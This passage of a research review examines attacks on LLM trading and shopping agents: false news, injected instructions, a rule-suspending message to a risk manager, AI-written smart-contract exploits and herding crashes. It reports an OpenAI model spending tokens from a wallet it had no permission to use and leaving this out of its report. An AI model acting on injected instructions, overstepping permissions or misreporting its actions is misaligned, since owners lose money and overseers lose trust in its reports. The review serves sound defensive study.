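The star's resistance to false reports may also have a drawback that nobody measured. False reports can read just like true ones, so a team that declines to act on a false report of an arrest may also decline to act on a true one. The researchers found that the star made the same decisions as the single agent on ordinary news, but only one of those eight decisions was a trade. A fair test would include genuine breaking news and count how often the star failed to act on it.

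Na and colleagues found that none of the four team designs they tested was safe in all conditions. In each design, they fed false news to one of three analysts to try to cause a sale or a purchase. The results with GPT-4.1 were as follows.

| How the team decides | False news aimed at a sale | False news aimed at a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.7% | 44.2% |
| Analysts revise their reports, then one agent decides | 1.7% | 14.2% |
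| Each agent passes its work to the next | 5.2% | 41.6% |
| One agent decides from all reports | 5.6% | 23.6% |

Voting almost eliminated the false sales but gave the worst result for purchases. The analysts already leaned towards buying, and on 44.6% of the relevant days at least one of the two unaffected analysts had voted to buy. On those days, the deceived analyst's vote was enough to complete a majority. When the researchers fed false news to two analysts, the attack's success rate rose to 68.7%.

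The last design in the table resembles Wang and Saxena's star, but it was far from the most secure. With another model, Qwen3, the attack success rate for purchases was 67%, based on only 45 decisions. An aggregator is therefore not enough by itself. How much it helps depends on whether the unaffected analysts' reports contradict the false story and whether the final model gives those reports enough weight.

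The risk manager, which makes the final decision, is also a single point of failure. When Na and colleagues gave it a message that claimed authority to suspend its rules, the team of agents made the attacker's trade more than 95% of the time. This attack requires access to an agent's prompt inside the system, as in the TradeTrap experiments, so an outsider could not normally carry it out.

A third study, *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026), found a more useful way to organise disagreement. Its agents traded Apple shares over one month of 2021 while reading hostile social media posts. The attacker supplied between 15% and 75% of the posts that the social media analyst read. Posts that were randomly positive or negative did little harm, but persistently negative ones reduced a single agent's return for the month by 5–6 percentage points. An ordinary team's return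 fell by less than 1 point at the lowest share of hostile posts and by 4.4 points at the highest.

The researchers then gave one coordinator only the case for buying and another only the case against, and had a third agent weigh the two. This team lost at most 1.3 points. Another version, in which three coordinators each compared a different pair of sources, did about as well. Unlike the debaters in Wang and Saxena's test, these coordinators could not adopt each other's conclusions.

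The test favoured any design that discounted bad news, because Apple's shares rose that month. The same caution could have lost money in a month with real bad news. Sua and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small Qwen model and got a similar ranking, but they used the same stock and month.

### Changed decisions and lost money

An attack can change many of an agent's decisions without losing the victim much money. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of trading on six stocks with accounts that held $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. Constant false bad news left the accounts $309 worse off on average. Constant false good news left them $1,309 better off, mainly because one stock, Micron, rose sharply. The agent took much more risk, committing about $16,000 in response to each false item.

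The bitcoin experiment gave a similar result. The strongest attack reduced the agent's return only from 23.5% to 22.3%. Three weaker attacks changed fewer decisions and happened to raise the return, in one case to 52.7%.

In the team experiments by Na and colleagues, the attack on the risk manager changed 97% of the decisions it could have changed, but a typical successful attack did not change the value of a $100,000 portfolio. Many of the changed decisions were orders to sell something the team didn't own or to buy something it already held. Sustained attacks did more damage. False news cut the voting team's lead over holding each asset from 12.3 percentage points to 0.3.

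None of these studies measured an attacker's profit in a live market. To profit from a false report, the attacker would have to trade before the agents did, and the agents' orders would have to move the price. Wang and Saxena estimate that trading ahead of one agent with $20,000 to spend would earn $5–20 in a thinly traded stock, and less in a large one. To make $10,000 by their rough formula of $10 per agent, an attacker would need about 1,000 agents to react to the same post. The experiments show that agents are easy to manipulate, but exploiting them this way would be profitable only if many of them reacted together.

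### Whether similar agents move together

The false Associated Press tweet of 2013 is the usual precedent for a mass reaction, but the hackers had taken over a trusted news account, which gave them a far greater advantage than simply being able to post. Wang and Saxena also know of no estimate of how many automated programs read the tweet. The episode is good evidence that markets can react to false news within minutes, but weak evidence of how language models would behave.

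*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* gave three 2026 models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) a position of 300 shares and a false, unsourced headline about an investigation by the US stock market regulator. Luna sold in 77% of cases, and the other two sold every time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position.

They also replayed four old hoaxes, three of them with small changes. One was a fake press release from 2000 that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes.

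| Hoax | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | Sold 100% | Sold 100% | Sold 100% |
| Associated Press tweet, 2013 | Nearly always held | Sold 99% | Sold 96% |
| Explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | Nearly always held | Sold 99% | Sold 90% |
| Fake Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | Sold 0% | Sold 25% | Sold 97% |

All the models responded the same way to one hoax, but their responses to another differed sharply. Luna's explanations usually cited the need to confirm the tweet and the Pentagon report. The claim that agents would act alike is therefore well supported for copies of one model and for some headlines, but not across models in general.

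The models' memory of the real event also affects their responses. The figures for the 2013 tweet come from a version that referred to "the President". When the researchers restored Barack Obama's name, Gemini's rate of selling fell from 96% to 28%, and most of its other replies recognised the hack or called the tweet a hoax. A model that passes a test based on a famous hoax may be remembering that hoax, which won't help it against a new one.

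The models behaved much less alike when they saw only a price change. Luna never traded without a headline, DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if its position was losing money, and Gemini sometimes bought more. Every model in the test began with the same shares. Real customers give their agents different instructions and own different stocks, and many wouldn't own the affected stock at all, so their agents couldn't sell it.

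To test how a shared reaction could affect prices, the researchers built a simulated market for one stock and filled it with agents that copied the models' measured decisions. Each agent held 300 shares worth $100 each and took four minutes to decide. They counted a price fall of at least 5% as a crash. One false headline caused a crash in 30% of runs with 150 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and every run with 300 or more.

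These numbers depend on how much trading the stock can absorb. In the simulation, selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%, which is typical of a thinly traded stock. The 300 agents together held $9 million, and nearly all saw the headline. Moving the price of a heavily traded stock such as Apple would take many more agents. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of LLM agents in financial markets, calls simultaneous selling by similar agents a plausible risk. It treats market simulations as a way to generate hypotheses, and that description fits this simulation.

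Agents that react alike can also make a market work better. In another simulation, by Ross and colleagues, the stock's true value changed twice and the agents had accurate information about it. As the researchers replaced more of the random traders with language models, the price followed the true value more closely. Similar reactions become dangerous when the agents share a source that is wrong, so an attacker who can corrupt that source benefits from them.

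### Confirmation and limits outside the model

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* also tested several safeguards in a simulated market with 400 agents. Requiring a second source before acting on a headline prevented the crash. Freezing the agents' orders after a sudden price fall, without waiting for the model, reduced the average fall from about 9.6% to 1.1%. The trading pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks never started in 300 runs, because it compares the price with its recent average and the agents' orders arrived over several minutes.

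Stop-loss orders made things much worse by setting off a chain of forced sales like the one Brunnermeier and Pedersen described. In 400 of 450 runs, the price fell by more than half. A rule that stopped an agent from trading after a 3% loss, without selling its shares, did not have this effect.

Published designs mostly lack such safeguards. None of the 15 academic trading systems reviewed in the same study both recorded where a news item came from and checked it against another source. None described a way to halt trading without waiting for a language model. Seven had released their code, and none of these enforced a stop-loss or a limit on position size outside the model. However, these seven were research prototypes that could not place real orders. Commercial services can add their own limits, as Coinbase does by capping order size.

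A second source helps only if it is independent of the first. The four replayed hoaxes originally spread through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press release service, so a program that checked only the name of the source would probably have accepted them all. In the simulation, when half of the 400 agents wrongly treated the headline as confirmed, the market still crashed in 88% of runs. It crashed in no runs when the order freeze and the 3% loss rule were also in place.

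## Experiments with AI as the attacker and in markets of agents

People designed most of the attacks in the experiments so far, but a language model can also do the attacker's work. Researchers have measured this mainly by giving models smart contracts with known flaws and adding up the money the models could take. In these tests, an AI agent reads a contract's code, looks for a flaw and writes a program to exploit it. The program runs on a private copy of the blockchain as it stood before a real theft, so nobody loses money.

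### Simulated thefts from flawed contracts

Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench in 2025, in a project for Anthropic and MATS, a research training programme. The test consists of 405 smart contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent has an hour to attack each one and succeeds if it gains at least 0.1 ether, or 0.1 BNB on BNB Smart Chain. Ten models, with up to eight attempts each, together exploited 207 of the contracts and took a simulated $550.1 million.

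Accounts of these thefts are public and may have been in the models' training data. The researchers therefore looked separately at contracts that thieves exploited after that data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these (56%), for up to $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 did best, exploiting 13 of 20 contracts for $3.7 million.

Two flaws account for 92% of the $4.6 million. In one of these cases, called FPC, Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, nearly all of its total, by attacking many contracts that shared the flaw. GPT-5 took $1.12 million in the same case. The amount stolen depended mostly on how much money the contracts held and how thoroughly the model exploited the flaw. Xiao and colleagues found no meaningful link between a theft's complexity and its value.

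Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, repeated the test in May with 12 thefts reported after 1 January 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the general public, exploited all 12 contracts for a simulated $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million.

The amount that new models stole in simulation doubled about every 1.3 months in the original test, and Cheng and colleagues put the doubling time for Anthropic's latest models at 0.7 months. That pace would multiply the total more than 100,000 times in a year, far beyond all the money that smart contracts hold, so it can't last long. With only 12 contracts, exploiting one more that holds a lot of money can also look like a large jump in ability. The share of contracts exploited is a steadier measure, and it rose almost as sharply, from 2% to 56% in a year in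 the original test.

The May results cover only Anthropic's models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites sceptics who point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of other cybersecurity tests. Anthropic released a slightly stronger model, Mythos 5, in June, so current agents can probably do more than the May results suggest.

### The cost of searching

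Every contract in SCONE-bench had a flaw that somebody had already exploited. An attacker has to find flawed contracts among many sound ones, and pays for the searches that find nothing. To estimate this cost, Xiao and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent token contracts on BNB Smart Chain. None had a known flaw, and each token had at least $1,000 available in exchange pools. Both models found the same two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation. The GPT-5 search cost $3,476 in model fees, or $1.22 per contract.

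Both flaws soon proved real. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money that one flaw had put at risk. Four days after the agents found the other flaw, a thief used it to take about $1,000.

Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, give a formula for whether a search of this kind pays:

Π = ρ · P · S · R − C

Π is the expected profit per contract, and ρ is the share of contracts with an exploitable flaw. P is the chance that the agent finishes while the flaw is still open, and S is the chance that its exploit works. R is the average amount taken, and C is the cost of examining one contract.

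In the GPT-5 search, ρ · P · S was 2 in 2,849, or about 0.07%, and R was $1,847. Expected revenue was about $1.30 per contract, which left about 8 cents after costs, or $218 for the whole search. If the search had missed either of the two flaws, it would have lost roughly $1,000 or more.

The $1.22 covers only model fees. Gervais and Zhou add $3 per contract for other infrastructure in their own calculations, and at that rate the search would have lost more than $8,000. But a thief could spend less by choosing contracts more carefully, since Xiao and colleagues used only simple filters. Newer models are also more efficient, with the amount of text processed per successful exploit falling by 70% over four generations of Claude models. The search is good evidence that an agent can find unknown flaws but weak evidence that doing so was already a good business in late 2025.

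Gervais, at University College London, and Zhou, at the University of Sydney, also built an attacking agent called A1. They tested it with six models on 36 contracts that thieves had exploited, and at least one model succeeded on 26 of them. On the 27 contracts from an older test called VERITE, the success rate was 63%. One contract accounted for $8.59 million of the $9.33 million total yield, and five of the 26 successes yielded almost nothing. OpenAI's o3-pro succeeded in 54% of its runs at an average cost of $3.59, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 15% at an average of 3 cents.

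A1 was slow, but it usually had plenty of time. Its runs took 6 to 34 minutes on average, depending on the model, and half of the flaws whose lifetimes the researchers could measure had stayed open for more than 24 days.

Starting a week late cuts an attacker's chance of finishing in time with a working exploit from 14–47% to 6–21%, a drop of a little more than half. Gervais and Zhou report the chance of success as falling from 86–89% to 6–21%, but the higher range includes runs that finish in time without a working exploit.

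They also estimate that searching for flaws becomes profitable for an attacker when an exploit is worth $6,000, but for a defender only at $60,000. This tenfold gap would follow if defenders who reported a flaw were rewarded with a tenth of the money at risk. Contract owners who search their own code have more to gain, because they avoid the whole loss.

### Attack compared with repair

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on both attack and repair, using past thefts from nine blockchains. An agent running on GPT-5.5 took on average 44% of what the real thief had taken, at a cost of $2.39 per contract, while DeepSeek V4 Pro took 37% at a cost of $0.37. The GPT-5.5 agent repaired only 23% of contracts.

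Attack (44%) and repair (23%) were tested differently, so the gap between the scores doesn't mean that attack is twice as easy. An attacking agent got partial credit for taking part of the money, but a repair counted only if it stopped the attack and left ordinary transactions working. GPT-5.5 stopped the attack in 48% of cases, but about half of those repairs broke something else. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 99% of attacks but left only 1% of the contracts in working order. The repair test also used fewer contracts, because owners can't change the code of most contracts once they are on the blockchain.

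In both tests, the researchers told the agent which function was flawed and what kind of flaw it had. A real attacker would have to find this out, and when Huang and colleagues tested detection separately, the best agent scored 37.5%. The $2.39 is the cost of exploiting a flaw that has already been found, so it can't be compared with the $1.22 cost of searching an unknown contract.

Scores are higher on EVMbench, which OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec released in February 2026. Agents exploited 72.2% of a selected set of flaws and detected up to 45.6% of a larger set. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) criticise the test in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* for covering only 14 combinations of model and software and for taking the flaws from auditing contests. OpenZeppelin (2026), which sells contract audits, found that at least four of the flaws labelled highly severe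 cannot be exploited in practice, so an agent could lose marks for correctly ignoring them.

All of these systems attacked contracts that follow fixed rules, not LLM trading agents. An agent with money in one of those contracts would still have lost it along with the other depositors.

### Bots written in advance

An attacker may have weeks to exploit a contract flaw but usually has less than a minute to sandwich a trade. A victim's trade on Ethereum typically spends 23–35 seconds in the mempool, and Base can give a preliminary confirmation within 200 milliseconds. A model that reasons for several minutes would miss the trade even if no other attacker were competing for it.

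In EVAGE, Wen and colleagues avoided this delay by using four GPT-5.4 agents to write a bot's code in advance. One agent coordinates the other three, which write and correct the parts of the program that collect data, plan trades and test the result. The finished bot contains no language model, so it can respond as quickly as one written by a person.

| Event or task | Time |
|---|---|
| Simplest Ethereum sandwich bot plans a trade (median) | 0.0002 seconds |
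| Slowest EVAGE bot plans a trade (90% of cases) | Up to 0.66 seconds |
| Ethereum adds a block | 12 seconds |
| A1 run with Gemini 2.5 Flash (average) | 5.9 minutes |
| A1 run with o3-pro (average) | 34 minutes |
| Contract flaws stay open (half of those measured) | More than 24 days |

The planning times leave out the time needed to send a transaction across the network, which depends on the operator's equipment.

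Wen and colleagues tested the bots on more than 1.5 million past blocks from each of Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain. The system reproduced six published strategies, adapted them to other exchanges and blockchains, and produced five variants, for less than $60 in model fees. The longest adaptation job with a reported time took 2.4 hours. Human experts checked the code that reproduced the published strategies.

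The variants earned between 1.02 and 16 times as much as the strategies they came from, but none was a new kind of attack. Each kept the original order of trades and looked for a more profitable trade size, using a search method already in the code the agents had. On one type of exchange, however, a variant earned about a third less than the original.

These revenues are upper limits because Wen and colleagues replayed each past trade separately and assumed the bot had unlimited money, faced no rivals and paid nothing to block builders. The strategy with the highest revenue can require hundreds of times as much money as the victim's trade. In live markets, rival bots also bid away much of the profit, as Heimbach and colleagues found for trades that many bots could see.

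EVAGE therefore makes a bot easier to program, but a searcher still needs money, a fast connection and a place in the block. For trades that bots already attack, an extra bot may make little difference to the victim. In Lin and colleagues' model, the victim pays the same bad price however many bots compete. Easier programming could matter more on new exchanges and blockchains, where few searchers have programmed bots yet. Wen and colleagues say that profits are unusually high in this early period, and that searchers had adapted to one new network, zkSync, within a month.

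Slow reasoning matters much less in attacks that don't depend on reacting to a pending trade. A model has time to look for flaws in a contract, write a false news story or negotiate a sale. People spent weeks preparing the trap that caught jaredfromsubway.eth, so half an hour of reasoning would not have delayed them.

### Spending from somebody else's wallet

In all of these tests, researchers told the model to look for exploits or trading profits. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that a model at OpenAI spent somebody else's tokens without any such instruction. On 26 June 2026, the research model was working on a crypto trading app that it had to run on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum. It needed test tokens for the network's fees but had no funded wallet. After failing to get free tokens, it paid the fees from a wallet it had no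 permission to use.

The tokens had little real-world value. According to OpenAI's logs, the model considered whether it had permission, then decided that the spending was acceptable, partly because the tokens had no cash value. It finished the task but left the spending out of its final report. OpenAI discovered the spending on 25 September, during an audit of earlier runs. The company considered the model's reasoning the main risk, because a model that considers an action harmless may take it without the owner's consent.

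The incident is good evidence that a model may take funds as a step towards an unrelated goal. It is weaker evidence that a model would take valuable assets, because the model's justification would not apply to them. The model didn't exploit another trader's behaviour, so this was not predation. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that ROME, an experimental Alibaba agent, also acted without instructions when it mined cryptocurrency during training. Neither report compares its incident with the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, so they don't show how common such behaviour is.

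The model left the spending out of its report. If a trading agent did the same, an owner who relied on the agent's own account would not learn of the spending, but a separate record of every transaction would show it. OpenAI has since blocked internet connections in similar tests and extended its monitoring to all of a model's activity.

### A market of shopping agents

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied a simulated market in which language models acted for both customers and businesses. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, created up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one. The study scores each purchase as

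utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets all of the customer's requirements and 0 if it misses any. Value is twice the average price of what the customer wants. A customer who pays $10 for a meal therefore gains $10 if it is suitable and worth $20 to them, but loses $10 if it lacks a requested item.

When the customers' agents chose from the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Longer lists made the results worse. In the larger restaurant market, increasing an ordinary search from three results to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was on its lowest reasoning setting, so it might have done better at a higher one. Most of the models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses on a long list.

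The researchers then tried to manipulate the agents through one business's description of itself. Some versions contained false awards, invented reviews or frightening claims about competitors, and others contained injected instructions to choose that business.

| Customer's model | False claims | Injected instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
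| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the stronger version |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the business | Often all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Many more payments, especially with false awards or reviews | Often all payments |
| Qwen3-4B | Many more payments, especially with false awards or reviews | Often all payments |

The better models' resistance to false claims seems to conflict with Wang and Saxena's experiments, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on almost half of the false headlines. The difference in tasks may explain this. A shopping agent has to compare menus, amenities and prices, which it can do without considering a restaurant's awards. A trading agent has to respond to news, and a false report of an arrest is directly relevant to its decision. The shopping result is therefore weak evidence that the same model would resist false market news.

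Every model was strongly biased towards the first offer it received, accepting it 60–100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that replies first, though it was 4.5-fold in GPT-4.1's most balanced test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all the manipulation but still accepted the first offer every time in some tests.

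These percentages don't measure how much money the bias costs. A related test of whether agents favoured the business at the top of the search results used three identical businesses. If the competing offers were also equally good, taking the first one did the customer no harm. A test with better offers arriving later would show how much an agent loses by not waiting.

The researchers wrote the false claims for the businesses' agents. The agents didn't learn from earlier sales. The experiments show which customers' agents a dishonest business could exploit, but not whether a business's agent would be dishonest on its own.

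### Hard bargaining, deception and theft

Bansal and colleagues cite earlier experiments with pairs of negotiating agents, in which personality and persuasion affected the outcome. An agent that negotiates well can leave the other side with less money without doing anything wrong. The study's scoring rule helps separate this kind of hard bargaining from more harmful conduct.

Suppose a suitable meal is worth $20 to a customer and usually costs $10. If a restaurant's agent accepts no less than $15, the customer gains $5 instead of $10 but is still better off than with no meal. The customer's agent has information about what it is buying and can try another restaurant.

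Deception changes what the customer thinks it is buying. If the restaurant falsely promises parking that the customer needs, the customer pays $10 for something worth nothing in the study. Theft requires no agreement to buy anything, as when the OpenAI model spent tokens from a wallet it had no permission to use. An injected instruction to pay a stranger has the same result for the owner, even though the owner's agent sends the money.

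A business that knows about the first-offer bias could exploit it without lying, by replying at once and asking $19 for the meal. The customer would still gain $1, but would have gained $10 by waiting for an ordinary offer. This is predation in the sense used here, because the business profits from a predictable habit at the customer's expense. Bansal and colleagues did not test whether businesses could raise their prices in this way.

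An agent that swaps tokens in a pool doesn't bargain, because a formula sets the price. It could still lose money through the same habit if it accepted the first pool or quote it found. The owner can prevent this with ordinary code that collects several quotes, compares what the agent would receive after fees, and passes only the best ones to the model.

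## What the evidence predicts for agents trading with agents

The forecast that programs will regularly take money from LLM agents depends on five premises: agents control enough money to be worth attacking, attackers can find them, one attack works on many agents at little cost, attackers seldom face consequences, and owners are slow to adopt defences. The evidence for these premises ranges from complete blockchain records to opinions at an industry conference.

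### The money within reach

Ye and colleagues report 140 million agent payments worth $43 million in total, an average of about 31 cents each. At a slippage tolerance of 1%, a sandwich attack on a trade of that size could take at most a third of a cent.

Ye and colleagues give no source for their total, but it is close to a count of x402 payments on Base in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). x402 is a protocol that lets a program pay for a web service as part of requesting it. The server replies with a price, the program signs a payment for exactly that amount, and a company called a facilitator submits the payment and covers the network fee. That fee averaged about a quarter of a cent, so the two transactions of a sandwich attack would cost more than the attack could earn. A bot also couldn't carry out such an attack, because the payment is for a fixed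 amount and there is no pool price to move.

Most of these payments also don't seem to be purchases. Ling and colleagues found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million over the 280 days to June 2026. About 21% were fictitious: wallets paid themselves or sent money around a closed loop. In one campaign, three wallets paid themselves 27 million times and all stopped within the same two seconds. Another 64% of payments stayed within groups of linked wallets. These could include a payment company's internal transfers for real customers, so the researchers give only a range for genuine spending. At most $20.3 million was genuine, and they could trace only $187,861 to a service they could name.

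Other counts are also small. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts x402's adjusted volume since May 2025 at about $15.0 million. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), written for the blockchain intelligence company TRM Labs, found $52.7 million across three blockchains, of which $25.6 million looked like commerce. Hodge used two tests to estimate how much of that commerce came from agents. Under the stricter test, 0.6% appeared to, or about $154,000 in total, and under the looser test, 7.5%, or about $1.9 million. Hodge's monthly figure of $5,000–11,000 fits the stricter test, while the looser one implies roughly $120,000 a month. Both tests exclude programs that always pay the same price, so they may miss agents that keep using one service.

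Recent payments are even smaller. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found 11.6 million x402 payments on Base in the 30 days to early August, averaging 5.5 cents. The 16,892 wallets that paid spent an average of about $38 each, so an attacker who diverted all of a typical wallet's payments for the month would earn only that much. But a wallet may hold much more than it spends, and an attacker could take more by injecting an order to send the whole balance.

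Much larger sums sit in vaults, which are smart contracts that pool depositors' money and trade it under a manager's strategy. In late November 2026, ASPERN's *Agents in vaults*, a page on a site that tracks automated finance, listed $4.68 billion in 356 vaults that showed signs of automated execution. That is about $13 million per vault, more than thieves took from jaredfromsubway.eth after weeks of preparation. However, the managers had not declared that software ran these vaults. Another 2,392 vaults were declared to be run by software or were on platforms built for it, and they held only $669,400, about $280 each.

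Neither group is a count of LLM traders. ASPERN's *The autonomous share of capital* cautions that automated execution doesn't show that an AI system manages the vault, and many of the large vaults could follow fixed rules. The site's numbers are also uncertain, because its all-time total for payments between agents was $1.0 million on the earlier page but $170,213 on the later one. An all-time total can't fall, so the site must have changed its method or corrected an error.

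There is good evidence from payments that agents are poor targets, but the evidence from trading is weak because nobody has published a total for the money that LLM agents manage. The blockchain figures also leave out brokerage accounts, and Robinhood alone has more than 150,000 customers with agentic accounts.

### Finding the agents

Agents are hard to identify on a blockchain because, as Hodge points out, a scheduled script leaves the same records as an agent. ASPERN could name the agent behind only 876 of the 83,756 addresses that had made agent payments, about 1%.

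Some owners make their agents easier to find by listing them in a public registry under ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for agent identities. Jin and colleagues sampled registered agents that offered services to other programs and traced them to 605 wallets. Of these, 445 had sent transactions between January and the start of August 2026. They had made 13,079 trades on decentralised exchanges and granted 8,146 token approvals. An attacker could compile the same list and study each wallet's habits, although registration doesn't prove that a language model makes the decisions.

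Many attacks don't require a list of agents. A sandwich bot can exploit any vulnerable trade, whoever sent it. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page doesn't need to know which visitors are agents, because only programs that read and follow the instructions will pay. Identifying agents matters most when an attacker sets an expensive trap for one large wallet. There is direct evidence that attackers could find such wallets, but none that they have used the registry to do so.

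### Attacks that reach many agents

Small payments can still add up if one attack reaches enough agents. An attack makes money when

N · s · v > C

where N is the number of agents it reaches, s is the share that it deceives, v is the average amount taken from each victim, and C is the attacker's cost.

The fake documentation site that Zscaler found asked for about $3. In the public competition described earlier, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If those rates applied to the fake site, the attacker would need to reach about 667,000 agents running Claude Opus 4.5 to collect $10,000, or about 39,000 running Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both numbers exceed the 16,892 wallets that made x402 payments in a month. If the attacker could take $1,000 from each victim, reaching 2,000 agents would be enough even at the lower success rate. These are rough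 illustrations, because the competitors wrote their attacks for other tasks.

Attacks can cost very little. EVAGE's model fees for writing and adapting a whole set of trading bots were less than $60, and one malicious add-on can be used against every agent that installs it. Directories of services are also easy to flood. Ling and colleagues found that two operators had posted 77% of the Base listings in Coinbase's x402 catalogue, though those listings had earned only about $2,234. Nothing suggests they were traps, but a scammer could fill a directory the same way.

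Ryan Kirkley, who runs the payments company Global Settlement Network, made a similar argument at a conference in August. He said hackers used to ignore people with $20,000 because each attack took too long, but "Now I can have an agent that goes after everyone" (The Block, *AI agents could make today's billion-dollar crypto hacks look like 'pennies'*, 2026). He offered no data, and he was talking about attacks on people's passwords and wallets as well as on their agents.

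An attack could also spread from one agent to the next. Mao and colleagues cite an experiment called Prompt Infection, in which an injected instruction told each agent to pass it on in its messages. A single compromised agent could affect a whole network this way. They add that limits on individual agents can't prevent harm from many agents reacting alike, since each agent's orders may be within its limit. They recommend market-wide trading pauses and, for large fleets, a mix of models.

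Three broader works describe how these harms could happen but don't estimate how often they will. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, divides failures among agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It argues that agents that are safe individually may be unsafe together. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, warns that a large agent economy is likely to emerge without planning and with few barriers between it and the human economy, so a crash in one could spread to the other. *AI Agent Traps* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, classifies web content designed to manipulate visiting agents.

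Agents currently seem to do little business with each other. In Ling and colleagues' data, payments flow from groups of wallets to a central recipient and rarely go back. The 40 largest recipients have almost no payers in common. A failure that spread only through payments would therefore not travel far, though agents can pass on bad instructions without paying each other.

This premise has the best experimental support of the five. Researchers have repeatedly shown that the same text can deceive several models, and Zscaler found real websites set up to do it. The evidence does not include a confirmed group of victims.

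### Consequences for attackers

Marino and Juels (2026) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that four properties of blockchains make harmful agents unusually hard to stop. No bank or government can halt a transfer, and nobody can reverse it. Addresses are not tied to names. Smart contracts carry out deals automatically, so criminals can do business without trusting each other.

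In their main example, an agent told to increase its holdings launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The contract keeps attracting victims after somebody shuts the agent down. A bait contract could do the same, because nobody can remove it from the blockchain. Investigators might also struggle to trace it to a particular agent, or even to tell that an agent created it.

Marino and Juels reason from the design of blockchains and don't measure harm. They acknowledge exceptions: exchanges that convert crypto into ordinary money can check their customers' identities, and the companies that issue the largest dollar tokens can freeze those tokens. The second exception is important for agents. Hodge found that 99.6% of x402 payments by value were in USDC, which its issuer can freeze. But a freeze helps only if someone reports the theft before the thief swaps the USDC for ether, and an owner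 may not notice a $3 loss for weeks.

The known cases are mixed evidence for the premise. The Peraire-Bueno acquittals suggest that some ways of exploiting bots carry little criminal risk in the United States. But 80% of the money taken from Grok's wallet was returned, possibly because the token's holders had identified the attacker. The argument for the premise is good, but only a handful of cases bear on it, and in none of them did a court consider an attack on an LLM agent.

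### The pace of defence

Ghosh's tests of wallet limits showed that working defences already exist, so agents' protection now depends on how quickly developers adopt them. Jin and colleagues classified 377 problem reports from 117 public software projects that connect agents to blockchains. The most common problem, in 118 of the reports, was a missing security control. One tool let an agent run any command on its computer, and another wrote passwords into its ordinary activity logs.

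By August 2026, projects had responded substantively to about 55% of the reports, while another 78 reports had received no visible response. Some projects had made improvements, such as separating the signing key from the rest of the agent or adding a confirmation step before payments.

These numbers measure exposure only indirectly. Language models classified the reports, and a missing control doesn't mean that anyone exploited the gap. Public projects may also be less secure than commercial services, or may just disclose more of their faults. Commercial defaults can be loose too. For example, Coinbase's order limits are off until the customer sets them. The evidence supports the view that many products lack basic protections, but it doesn't show that defences are falling further behind attacks.

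### What could keep losses small

The first argument on the other side is that models have improved. Simple injected instructions now succeed much less often against some models, and a lower success rate (s in the formula above) can make a cheap attack unprofitable. This argument is strong for mass attacks meant to take a few dollars at a time, but weaker for false news, which has deceived newer models too.

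A second possibility is that the more valuable purchases will stay on networks that can reverse them. Visa says that agents' consumer-sized purchases already fit existing card systems. Cards are a poor fit for tiny payments because, as Jin and colleagues note, a fixed fee of 30 cents would use up nearly all of a 31-cent payment. If card networks take the large purchases, blockchains will be left with payments that are hardly worth stealing. Visa has an obvious interest in this outcome, but the fee arithmetic supports it. Token trading would stay on blockchains, along with the risk of losing a whole wallet.

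Identity and reputation systems could help an agent avoid dishonest partners. ERC-8004 lets agents receive public ratings, and Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 registered identities and 527,270 ratings. But use is uneven across blockchains. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities and 2% of the ratings, while Base had 10% of the identities and 79% of the ratings.

The ratings also look easy to fake. ASPERN found that ten addresses had written 34% of the 908,930 ratings in its data, and that 92% of rated agents had only one rater. A dishonest operator can create many identities and have them praise each other. Even a record of honest trades can be used to lure a victim, as when jaredfromsubway.eth made real profits from contracts that were later used to rob it. A reputation protects a trader only if building it costs more than its owner could gain by cheating.

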